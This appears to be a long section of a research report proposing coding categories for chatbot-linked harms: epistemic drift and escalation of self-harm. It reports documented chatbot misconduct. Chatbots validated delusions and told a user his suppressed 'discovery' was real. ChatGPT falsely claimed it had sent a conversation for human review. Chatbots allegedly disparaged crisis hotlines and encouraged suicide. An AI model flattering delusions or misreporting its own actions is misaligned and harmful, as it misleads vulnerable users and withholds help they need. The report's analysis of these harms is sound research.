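Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, credit the term "epistemic drift" to Hamilton Morrin and colleagues, who describe a "progressive weakening of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge structures". A user might trust the chatbot more than outside sources, or feel that mainstream knowledge no longer matters. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes a gradual change in how users judge truth and understand themselves, which they often don't notice. *An Echo Chamber of One* uses the term for the spiral from everyday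 use into AI-associated psychosis.

That last meaning would not work in a database because coders could recognise drift only after someone became psychotic, and they would have no category for people who changed their minds before that point. For incident reports, epistemic drift means that a person's beliefs, confidence or standards of evidence change gradually during chatbot use, but the person can still revise them.

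Epistemic drift can make a person more confident in a belief and reduce the evidence they require for it, without changing the belief itself. Suppose a woman has long suspected that her employer underpays her. After a month of conversations with a chatbot, she is certain of it and no longer thinks she needs to see the payroll records.

### Telling drift from its neighbours

| Neighbour | How drift differs | Question for the coder |
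|---|---|---|
| Delusion | The person can still doubt the belief | What did the person do when given a reason to doubt it? |
| Overvalued idea (an understandable belief that dominates someone's life) | Drift is a change over time, and the belief need not dominate | Did the belief take over before or during chatbot use? |
| Conspiracy belief | Drift can involve any subject | Did the person already believe it? |
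| Ordinary persuasion | The chatbot's bias does more of the work than the evidence | What did the person learn, and what did the chatbot leave out? |
| Loss of skill | A belief or standard changes, not just an ability | Does the person think differently, or only need more help? |

Nielsen and Osler warn that defining a delusion by its fixity does not distinguish it well from overvalued ideas, religious experience and conspiracy theories. Fixity is still the most useful test for coders, because reports sometimes describe how a person reacted to being challenged. For example, a man who shows his theory to a physicist and accepts the verdict can still revise it, but if he decides the physicist is part of a cover-up, he can keep it whatever anyone tells him.

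A chatbot can encourage that step. In one of the logs that Moore and colleagues coded, a user presented articles and accounts from personal contacts as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that the discovery was dangerous because others had "worked very hard to suppress" it.

Delusions often concern the person's own importance or safety, so coders should look harder for signs of fixity when someone believes they have a personal mission. Psychiatrists also hesitate to call a belief delusional if a whole community shares it, but this is less helpful for beliefs formed with a chatbot. Nielsen and Osler note that, unlike cult members, who have one another, a chatbot user has only an imitation of company. However, users can later find a community that shares their beliefs. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026)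 describes online networks, perhaps with thousands of members, whose members treat chatbot text about consciousness and spiritual awakening as revelation.

The border between delusions and ordinary beliefs is also gradual. According to *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fairly ordinary people hold delusion-like ideas, and the clinically important ones differ mainly in how much they preoccupy the person, how firmly the person holds them and how much distress they cause. A report form could rate all three.

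Drift is hardest to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. *BeliefShift* (2026), a proposed test of how AI systems handle changing opinions, calls a change of belief rational revision if evidence caused it and drift if the model's bias did. But a chatbot can combine evidence and bias by choosing true facts that suit the user. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, facts chosen this way misled even a perfectly rational simulated user, so drift does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the person.

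### A harm or only a change of mind

The case for recording drift as a mental health harm holds only if chatbots can change what people believe, the change comes from the chatbot's bias rather than from evidence, and the change damages people's mental health.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief in the conspiracy, and participants trusted AI more after it had promoted the conspiracy. Participants could still revise their beliefs, since later corrections reversed the increase in belief. But the researchers had told the chatbots to argue a side and allowed them to lie, so the experiments don't show how chatbots usually affect beliefs.

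It is harder to establish whether bias or evidence changed a particular person's mind. A transcript helps, because an investigator can check whether the chatbot mentioned the obvious objections. But a biased conversation is a fault in the product, and it doesn't necessarily mean the user was harmed.

The premise that epistemic drift damages mental health is not true in general. A retired engineer might become convinced, with a chatbot's encouragement, that he has disproved relativity. If he sleeps well, sees his friends and writes up his theory at weekends, he is mistaken but not ill. Nielsen and Osler hold that even psychosis concerns psychiatry only when it involves distress, dysfunction or suffering, and it would be odd to set a lower threshold for a milder state. They also warn that treating unusual beliefs as illness may make people afraid to tell a relative or a doctor about them.

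Counting drift only when distress or loss of function follows works better in some cases than in others. It gives a sensible result for the engineer, who becomes a case if he stops going to the doctor, or lies awake for weeks because no journal will reply. It works less well for a woman who leaves a strict religious group after months of discussing her doubts with a chatbot. Her family stops speaking to her and she is miserable. The rule would count her as a case, although people have always suffered for changing their minds and she may have had excellent reasons to leave.

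Distress or loss of function is therefore required, but the coder also needs some evidence that the chatbot encouraged the belief. If the woman had read widely and talked to former members, ordinary persuasion explains her decision well enough, but if the chatbot had told her every night that her parents were evil, the report belongs in the database. Coders should not have to judge whether her new beliefs are true, because they could not do so fairly in religion and politics.

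A report would count as a case of harmful drift when it meets all of these criteria:

- It describes a belief, a level of confidence or a standard of evidence that changed over at least a week of chatbot use.
- It describes conversations in which the chatbot encouraged the change.
- It includes some sign that the person could still doubt the belief at the time.
- It names distress or a loss of function that followed from the change.

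The one-week minimum is a convention that excludes single persuasive conversations. If nobody knows whether the person could still doubt the belief, the coder can enter the case as provisional. Reports of changed beliefs without distress or loss of function can stay in the database as descriptions of what the chatbot did.

### Allan Brooks in May 2025

The case of Allan Brooks is one of the best-documented examples of changed belief. Brooks talked to ChatGPT for nearly a month in May 2025 and gave the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had made discoveries on which the fate of the world depended. The chatbot encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National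 Security Agency about security flaws he had supposedly found.

Lehrer uses the case of Brooks, the father who asked about pi, as an example of a chatbot setting off psychosis. Adler also calls the episode "chatbot psychosis". Whether the episode was drift or delusion depends on which belief a coder considers and how firmly Brooks held it.

| What ChatGPT led him to believe | Compatible with drift if | Points to delusion if |
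|---|---|---|
| He had found critical flaws in internet security | He would have accepted an expert's correction | He took every correction as proof of a cover-up |
| The fate of the world was in his hands | He inferred it from the supposed flaws and wavered when he doubted them | He was certain of his mission whatever happened to the evidence |
| Signals from his future self showed that he could not die | He was speculating or playing along | He believed it, or took risks because of it |

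The claim about security flaws is the easiest to see as drift. Pages of fluent technical text could reasonably impress an untrained outsider, and experts can test the claim. The idea that he could not die is much closer to a psychotic symptom, because no ordinary mistake about mathematics or computers leads to it. If he believed it, he had probably moved from drift into psychosis, even if he had started with an error that anyone might make.

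Brooks eventually realised that ChatGPT had been misleading him. This does not settle whether he had experienced drift or delusion, because people also recover from delusions. A coder would need to check the transcript for any doubts he expressed before the end and how ChatGPT replied. If he could take a doubt seriously in the second week but not in the third, the record should show drift followed by delusion, with a date for each. Without that evidence, the fairest entries are "Delusion (provisional)" for the belief that he could not die and drift for the supposed security flaws.

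The harm is less uncertain. Brooks told OpenAI's support staff that the experience "had a severe psychological impact on me". Some of that distress may have come from learning that the belief was false, so a coder who looked for distress only during the period when he held the belief could miss it.

When he tried to report the case, ChatGPT told him that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to the support team, whose first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it stored. He answered that his message was "a serious report of psychological harm" and received another generic reply. OpenAI had no category for his report, even though, unlike most people with psychosis, he had recognised the problem within weeks and could describe it clearly.

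### How conversations could move a belief

One explanation for cases like this is that users and chatbots reinforce each other's false beliefs. Ashish Mehta and colleagues tested this explanation in *The Dynamics of Delusion* with 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages as endorsing a delusion.

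In the researchers' statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, but its influence fades. The half-life is the number of messages the affected speaker sends before this influence halves. The last column shows the average accumulated influence as a multiplier on the odds that a message is delusional (the probability that it is delusional divided by the probability that it is not).

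| Influence | Initial strength (logarithmic scale) | Half-life in messages | Typical effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot had a weaker but somewhat longer-lasting effect on users. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest cumulatively. It generates each reply from text that includes its earlier replies, so once it has called a theory a breakthrough, it tends to keep doing so. Making the chatbot less eager to agree with users would not solve this problem on its own.

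A version of the model without any influence from chatbot to user fitted the data significantly worse, but with this many messages even a slight influence would be statistically significant. The labelling model also received the three preceding messages as context, so a chatbot's delusional reply could have affected how it labelled the user's next message. Mehta and colleagues caution that the labels describe what people wrote, not what they believed.

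A single chatbot message lost half its influence on the user before they had sent another message, although the influence of repeated messages could build up. This accumulated influence remained detectable for about nine user messages, which may be less than an hour of conversation. The results support a feedback loop within chatbot conversations for people who became severely deluded. They do not show how a belief builds over weeks, or whether the same loop operates in people who can still change their minds.

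Nicholls and colleagues studied how chatbots respond in long conversations. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with a version of GPT-5. The team then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by prompts such as one describing a plan to stop psychiatric medication. Human raters scored most of the 200 replies for risky and safe behaviour, on scales from 0 to 3.

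GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 without any history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. When Lee asked after the full conversation whether he might be unwell, GPT-4o replied that "we are on the right track". Such a reply could turn drift into something worse, because it discourages the user just when he is ready to revise the belief. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score, by contrast, rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 after the full conversation. GPT-5.2 also gave safer replies with more history.

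The longer histories were also more delusional, so the study cannot separate the effect of length from that of content. Lee was fictional and could not drift, and all five models date from 2025 or earlier. *DelusionEval* (2026) partly addresses these limitations by testing newer models on real conversations from 18 people. It found more delusion-linked behaviour when the models received more of the earlier conversation. Long histories remain a risk, but the results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 show that a model can also use the history to detect that something is wrong.

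Both studies began with delusional conversations, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for problems in ordinary use. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used software to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations without reading users' messages themselves. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values.

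Fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of them, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Problems of all three kinds were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Users also rated these conversations higher than average, so a company that relies on ratings may reward the replies that cause drift.

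The word "potential" matters because the researchers could seldom see what users went on to believe or do. They did find people who had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude supported and had acted on them. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Regret is useful evidence for a coder because it shows that something went wrong and that the person can revise their view of it. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish distorted beliefs from lost skills. For example, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but still knows where they are.

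In a separate set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This does not establish that Claude got worse, because the mix of people sending feedback may have changed. The researchers analysed each conversation separately for privacy reasons, so they could have missed a belief that grew a little in each of thirty conversations.

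### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The best experiment on slow changes of belief, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), found very little change. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

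| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Part of the gap may reflect timing, because the open conversation came last and its effect had less time to fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would still be about four times that of eight weeks of covert argument.

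This is good evidence against the idea that a biased chatbot will steadily shift most of its users' views toward its own. Anyone who claims that many ordinary users are drifting has to explain why a chatbot built to shift their views barely did so.

The experiment is weaker evidence about personal beliefs like Brooks's. The experimental chatbot argued against what people already thought, whereas a sycophantic chatbot builds on it. Economic policy may also come up rarely in everyday chatbot use, and people hear about it from newspapers, colleagues and political parties. Someone who wonders whether he is a genius, or whether his wife despises him, may discuss it only with the chatbot.

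A user with a theory starts the conversation, asks the chatbot directly whether the theory is right, and may ask again every night. Velez and colleagues argue that earlier experiments overstate the danger to democracy because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, but this user enters one voluntarily. His situation is closer to the open conversation that shifted opinion by 21 points than to covert persuasion, although nobody has measured how repeating such a conversation for a month affects a belief about oneself.

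An average can also hide rare cases. If one person in a hundred moved by 3.4 standard deviations and the other 99 did not move, the average shift would be 0.034 standard deviations, the same as in the experiment. Nothing suggests that this happened, but an incident database exists to find such people. Researchers who repeat the experiment should report both the average change and how many participants changed greatly.

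### Single events or change over time

Drift fits badly into a database of events because it can't be seen at a single point in time. In a 2026 Viewpoint article, Morrin and colleagues argue that the risk often arises without a single tipping point, as users move toward questionable convictions over days or weeks. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), which followed 15 models through 30 simulated days, points out that each reply can look harmless while the conversation as a whole shows someone getting worse.

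Mehta and colleagues noticed that some conversations seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually became sincere. A coder who read only the first week of such a conversation would exclude it as fiction, while reading only the last week might lead a coder to record a delusion without recording how it began.

The event a database can record is the damage. If a man resigns to work on his discovery, for example, his sister can report the date he resigned. The coder would use that as the incident date and separately enter an approximate date for when the change began, as with dependence. The reporter would also need to describe what the man believed before he used the chatbot, preferably with an old email or message, because relatives who know the outcome may misremember his earlier beliefs.

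Investigators can use these reports to identify a product that encourages drift, but not to estimate how common drift is. Many people who have drifted will see no problem, and most changes of belief never lead to anything as visible as a resignation. Estimating frequency requires measuring the same people repeatedly.

Companies could look for change across an account's conversations instead of scoring each one alone, and publish only the totals. Researchers outside the companies have little data because, according to *BeliefShift*, no large collection of conversations yet follows the same users' opinions over time. Even such a collection would show only what users told the chatbot. Surveys would have to ask the same people every few weeks how sure they were of beliefs that matter to them, what would change their minds and whom they would consult. The surveys should include both heavy users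 and people who use no chatbot, because beliefs also change without chatbots.

Such surveys need to be large. If one user in a thousand drifted seriously, a study as large as Velez and colleagues' would include about three such users, or one in each group. Researchers could instead randomly assign some consenting users to a less sycophantic version of their usual chatbot and compare them with those who keep the usual version. This would avoid the ethical objection to making anyone deluded, since the experiment would only reduce a suspected risk.

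Drift will probably be the least reliable of the four categories. Human raters in the study by Mehta and colleagues reached a kappa of only 0.53 when they judged whether a user's message endorsed a delusion, even though they could read the message itself. Coders of drift would have to compare two periods of a person's life, often from a relative's summary. Until a pilot test shows that coders can agree, a database should exclude drift reports from its headline totals and publish them as a separate, provisional count.

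## Escalation of self-harm

Coders will probably agree more often about self-harm than about drift, because drug safety researchers have already written and tested categories for self-harm. Self-harm escalates when a person moves from suicidal thoughts or self-harm urges toward planning, attempt or death during chatbot use. A coder cannot tell from the person's final state alone whether this has happened. For example, if a woman who began using a chatbot in January is planning her suicide in June, she has escalated if she had only passing thoughts of death in January, but not if she already had the same plan.

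### The states a record has to distinguish

| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | The person wishes to be dead or thinks about suicide |
| Planning | The person intends to act and has begun to work out how |
| Preparatory act | The person takes a step toward an attempt without starting it, for example by writing a farewell letter |
| Attempt | The person does something potentially harmful with at least some intent to die |
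| Death by suicide | The person dies as a result |
| Self-injury without intent to die | The person hurts themselves for another reason, such as to cope with a feeling |

The first five states run from less to more severe. Self-injury without intent to die needs its own code rather than a place in that sequence, since some people injure themselves for years and never want to die. Someone who self-injures and later begins to plan suicide has escalated.

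The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used assessment, divides suicidal ideation more finely, into five levels. *Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder* lists them in order as a wish to be dead, active suicidal thoughts, thoughts about a method, intent, and intent with a plan. A coder with a chat log could use these levels to identify when a user's ideation changed, even if relatives never noticed.

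The line between a preparatory act and an attempt affects how many attempts are counted. *Urgent Psychiatric Consultations for Suicidal Ideation and Behaviors in Italian Adolescents* classifies stopping oneself at the last moment as an aborted attempt. Under the Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA), which regulators use to code drug trials, the same behavior is a preparatory act. *Comparison of the Victorian emergency minimum dataset (VEMD) human intent coding descriptor* uses both a narrow definition of an attempt and a broad one that includes preparatory acts. A chatbot database could publish totals under both definitions.

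A report counts as a case of escalation when it meets all of these criteria:

- It describes suicidal thoughts, self-harm urges or a more severe state at an approximate date.
- It describes a later state that is more severe and is at least planning, also with a date.
- The person moved to the later state during a period of chatbot use, or within a month of the last conversation.

The one-month limit is a convention, as it is for chatbot-associated psychosis. Suicidal statements that a user makes only in fiction or research do not count. If a family knows only that a relative died, the coder enters the starting state as "unknown" and the escalation as provisional, but still counts the death as an adverse event. First-time suicidal thoughts are also an adverse event, even if the person goes no further, and the coder records them as ideation.

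Coders also have to keep the person's earlier state in the record after they learn the later one. *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies* follows C-CASA's rule that when several categories apply to one case, coders record only the most severe. That rule works for a single hospital visit, but in a record of escalation it would erase the state the person started in.

### How researchers recoded the antidepressant trials

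In 2003 American and British regulators became concerned that antidepressants might cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour in children and teenagers. The FDA wanted to pool the evidence from drug companies' trials, but the reports used inconsistent labels. Possible signs of suicidality were recorded in one trial as "emotional lability". In another, a child slapping herself in the face was labelled as a suicide attempt. The FDA decided that relying on these labels could lead it to restrict useful medicines without good reason or to miss a real danger, so it commissioned researchers at Columbia University to classify the events again.

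The material came from 25 trials of nine antidepressants, with 4,562 patients aged 6 to 17. The companies had searched their records for words that suggested self-harm and found 114 possibly suicidal events. To catch events the search had missed, the Columbia team added all accidental injuries, overdoses and serious adverse events, which brought the total to 427. The companies wrote a short narrative of each event. The FDA and the Columbia team then removed anything that could bias a rater, including the drug, the company, the patient's diagnosis, the original label and whether the patient took the drug or a placebo.

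Nine suicide experts from outside Columbia rated the narratives after training. Three of them independently placed each event in one of C-CASA's categories, which include self-injury of unknown intent and "not enough information". Written guidelines explained when the raters could infer intent from the circumstances if a patient had not stated it or had denied it. When the three disagreed, they reread the narrative and then discussed it.

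All three experts agreed from the start on 366 of the 427 events (85.7%), and the median intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.89. Four FDA reviewers who did not specialise in suicide then rated 15% of the narratives, a sample that included extra difficult cases. Their agreement with the experts was also high, with a kappa of 0.84. The C-CASA result shows that trained people can sort written accounts of self-harm consistently. The DSM-5 clinicians who had struggled to agree on self-injury had a different task, which was to diagnose a disorder from separate interviews.

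To compare the old labels with the new categories, the researchers used one event per patient.

| | Company labels | Expert categories |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly suicidal | 114 | 128 |
| Suicide attempts | 78 | 34 |

The experts added 26 cases the companies had missed and removed 12, nine of which were self-injury without intent to die. One added case involved an 11-year-old boy who was hospitalized after threatening to harm himself, but whose record listed only "exacerbation of major depressive disorder". The total rose slightly while the number of attempts fell by more than half, so a regulator who looked only at the total would have missed the fall in attempts.

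The FDA used the new categories to analyse 24 placebo-controlled trials. Patients on an antidepressant were 1.95 times as likely as patients on a placebo to have suicidal thoughts or behaviour (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98), which amounts to about two more patients in every hundred. None of the patients died by suicide. The estimate was lower and more precise than the FDA's earlier one, which had relied on the companies' labels. The agency required a boxed warning on antidepressants. In 2010, according to *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments*, it recommended that all trials in psychiatric patients use an assessment compatible with C-CASA.

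Recoding could not correct every fault in the trials. Nobody had asked all the patients about suicidal thoughts in the same way, so the reports depended on who happened to mention them. Patients on an antidepressant may have had more side effects, and so seen their doctors more often and had more chances to mention suicidal thoughts.

An AI incident database could copy most of this procedure. Its staff would search beyond the obvious labels, since a suicide may be filed under "Physical (death)" or "Overreliance and unsafe use". They would hide the product, the company and the chatbot's replies from the coders who classify what happened to the person. Other coders would judge the replies without knowing how the case ended, because they would probably judge a reply more harshly if they knew someone had died. Coders will still recognise famous cases, but these are a minority of reports.

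The database could not produce a risk estimate like the FDA's. The FDA could calculate one because the trials randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, but an incident database has no comparison group. Even perfect recoding would only make the count of harms more accurate, and a rate could still not be calculated from it.

### Encouragement, omission and good responses

What the chatbot did needs a separate set of codes, and one conversation can receive several of them.

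| Conduct | What the coder looks for |
|---|---|
| Encouraging | Replies that endorse suicide or self-harm, or present it as a good choice |
| Supplying information | Replies that would make an attempt easier; the public record notes only that this happened |
| Discouraging help | Replies that steer the person away from family, doctors or crisis lines |
| Failing to respond | The person gives a clear sign of danger and the chatbot does not direct them to human help |
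| Responding well | The chatbot recognises the danger, refuses harmful requests and directs the person to human help |

Such cases can currently appear together without any distinction. The AI Incident Database lists four incidents under the harmed group "ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation". Two are Adam Raine's death and the composite entry based on OpenAI's statistics. The third concerns Sophie Rottenberg, whose chat logs reportedly show that ChatGPT gave her supportive advice and helped with a farewell letter, but did not escalate her case to anyone. In the fourth, the mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, alleges that ChatGPT criticised crisis hotlines, validated her daughter's thoughts of self-harm and failed to trigger a human review. If these accounts are accurate, a company could address the criticism of hotlines by changing how the model replies,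 but it would need staff and procedures to provide human review.

Encouragement is usually easier to code than omission because it appears in the chatbot's words. To identify an omission, a coder needs a rule about what the chatbot should have done. Many people would not blame a friend who listened kindly to Rottenberg and told nobody, but they would expect more of a therapist, and there is no settled view on which standard applies to a chatbot. The rule in the table is deliberately modest and requires only a referral to human help. Coders record a company's failure to act on its own internal warnings separately.

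Lawyers draw a similar line, but coders should not take their codes from the legal claims, because lawyers choose claims for many reasons, including what they think they can prove. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises one side's motion, which describes eight lawsuits against OpenAI, five of them about deaths. Four of the five allege a violation of California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The fifth, Raine's, does not, although his parents accuse ChatGPT of encouraging him.

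A death after a good reply is still an adverse event. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to die, the chatbot urges him to call a crisis line and his sister, and he dies that night. If the database left out cases like his, it would contain only deaths after bad replies, and analysts could not learn whether good replies were followed by fewer deaths. The reply that seemed good might also turn out not to help.

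### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users. According to Courthouse News, the parents say that over several months ChatGPT went from helping with homework to acting as a "suicide coach". They argue that it was working as designed, "to continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed".

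On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve. The company wrote that its top priority was to avoid making "a hard moment worse", according to *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025). In its formal answer in November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

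| Question | What the parents allege | What OpenAI answers |
|---|---|---|
| What was his state before he used ChatGPT? | He began by using it for schoolwork | He told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before |
| Did ChatGPT encourage him? | It validated his most self-destructive thoughts and helped him plan | It directed him to seek help more than 100 times |
| Did OpenAI fail to act? | Its systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, as Fortune (2025) reports | The full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death |

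The two accounts could both be true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and validate a plan in the next. The number of referrals is also hard to interpret without the number of messages. Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, put the messages about Raine's mental health and suicidal thoughts at more than 3,000. If that figure and the referral count are roughly right and cover the same conversations, ChatGPT referred him to help about once in every 30 such messages. Neither number shows whether the referrals continued as he got worse.

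Raine's case would meet the definition of escalation on either account. If OpenAI is right that he had earlier suicidal thoughts, his starting state was ideation, and the complaint describes several attempts before his death. Those earlier thoughts affect the causality grade because they could explain the death without ChatGPT, but a chatbot can also make an existing danger worse. The fairest grade for now is "conditional", because the lawsuit may bring out the complete chat log and medical records. The coder would record as allegations that ChatGPT encouraged him, supplied information and discouraged him from getting help, and would record the referrals as the company's statement.

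No court has yet settled the dispute. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated Raine's case with others against OpenAI so that the cases could share evidence and rulings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while the Volokh Conspiracy counts 12. The difference may be due to another case that the judge declined to include for the time being in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026).

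The number of lawsuits has grown since then. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that in July lawyers expected it to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated cases at 33 on 1 December. On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the company was legally responsible. The growing number of lawsuits is poor evidence of a growing number of deaths, because publicity about the first cases leads other families to contact lawyers.

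### Judging whole conversations

Morrin and colleagues argue that safety researchers should judge chatbots by whole conversations. Most tests score a single reply or a scripted exchange of about five turns, but harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. They compare such testing to an alcohol programme that treats only people who are already jaundiced. Examiners of trainee doctors, by contrast, watch a whole interview with a patient or an actor.

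Morrin and colleagues describe a test, published by OpenAI in October 2025, of how its models reply about suicide and self-harm over 40 turns. The August version of GPT-5 gave desirable replies less often as the conversation got longer, while the October version stayed more stable. A test of single replies would have missed this difference. Anthropic also published results from longer conversations, but only as overall scores, so readers could not see whether its models got worse as conversations went on.

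The meaning of a reply can also depend on what came before it. "That sounds exhausting, and I'm here for you" is a kind response to someone who mentions a bad week. If a chatbot says much the same every night to a person whose plan for self-harm is becoming more definite, and never suggests telling anyone, it is failing to respond to the growing risk. A coder who read only one of those conversations might find nothing wrong.

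The lawsuit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, may be an example. His father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led to his son's suicide. He told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Neither word would trigger a safety filter. His father says the conversations taught Mathias that someone with his character was going to suffer. A coder could test that claim only by reading the conversations to see how the idea developed.

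Long transcripts also have limits as evidence. Morrin and colleagues warn that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. A reader who knows that someone died also tends to see a steady decline in conversations that contained good weeks. To check for this hindsight bias, researchers would need equally long conversations from people who had similar thoughts and recovered. Morrin and colleagues accept that single replies still matter, since one answer that supplies dangerous information can be harmful whatever came before it.

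Morrin and colleagues also question whether a chatbot should simply stop when someone mentions suicide. Studies of psychotherapy link ending too early to worse outcomes, and people who contact crisis lines often improve during the contact. This evidence is indirect, and they say it does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. But it complicates the allegation that OpenAI should have ended Raine's conversations, because doing so might have protected him or left him alone at a bad moment. Coders should therefore record whether the chatbot ended a conversation, and whether it first directed the person to someone else, without assuming that stopping was the safe choice.

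### People already at risk, and benefits nobody reports

People who are thinking about suicide have reasons to seek out a chatbot, which is available at night, costs little and does not alert their parents. Users who discuss suicide with a chatbot would therefore die by suicide more often than other users even if the chatbot had no effect on them. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the problem that leads people to a treatment also produces the bad outcome. Antidepressants raise the same difficulty because depressed people take them, so the FDA relied on randomised trials. Including a starting state in each record helps a little, because analysts can then compare people who began at the same level of risk.

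Some people also say that a chatbot helped them through a crisis. The Danish records search found both constructive and harmful use, and Morrin and colleagues consider many of the benefits real. But incident databases receive almost no reports of suicide attempts that were averted.

This could mislead a regulator. Suppose that in one month a chatbot leads 20 people to attempt suicide and keeps 60 others from doing so. The database can receive at most 20 reports. If the company then blocks all conversations about suicide, and nothing replaces them, the reports stop and the product looks safer, but 40 more people attempt suicide each month. If the chatbot had instead led 60 people to attempt suicide and kept 20 from doing so, the reports would also fall to zero after the block, but 40 fewer people would attempt suicide each month.

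Researchers had a similar argument about antidepressants. NEJM's *Slightly increased risk for suicidal ideation with antidepressant use* summarises an analysis of 27 trials in young people that measured both benefits and risks. Among those with depression, 61% improved on an antidepressant and 50% on a placebo. For anxiety disorders other than obsessive-compulsive disorder, the figures were 69% and 39%. The Pink Sheet's *Antidepressant pediatric risk re-examined* (2007) mentions a study that found rising suicide rates among young people in the United States and the Netherlands after the warnings, while prescriptions fell. *Duty to Warn* argues that the trials justified the boxed warning. National trends cannot show that the fall in prescriptions caused the rise in suicides. But side-effect reports could not have revealed any harm from reduced prescribing, because people do not report reactions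 to a medicine they did not take.

A harm database should note beside every total that it does not measure benefits. Critics then could not cite the lack of positive reports as evidence that chatbots never help, and companies could not assume that unmeasured benefits outweigh the recorded deaths. Staff should also ask everyone who reports a harm whether the chatbot ever helped the person harmed, and record the answer with a date. A chatbot might comfort a lonely teenager in January and help him plan his death in March, and a record of only the March conversations would not show when the change happened.

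Those answers would still come only from people who reported a harm. To measure both effects, Morrin and colleagues suggest supervised experiments with consenting users that compare different chatbot settings, including different ways of ending a conversation. For example, one group's chatbot could give a referral and keep talking, while another's could give the same referral and stop. Researchers would follow everyone in both groups, including those who got better.

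## A report form that separates outcome, chatbot behaviour and cause

The definitions of psychosis, dependence, harmful drift and escalating self-harm cover what happened to a person. A report also has to record what the chatbot did and how likely it is to have contributed, each in its own field. If a coder enters "chatbot encouraged a suicide attempt" as a single item and the chat log later shows no encouragement, an editor who deletes the item also deletes the record of the attempt.

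### Published schemes

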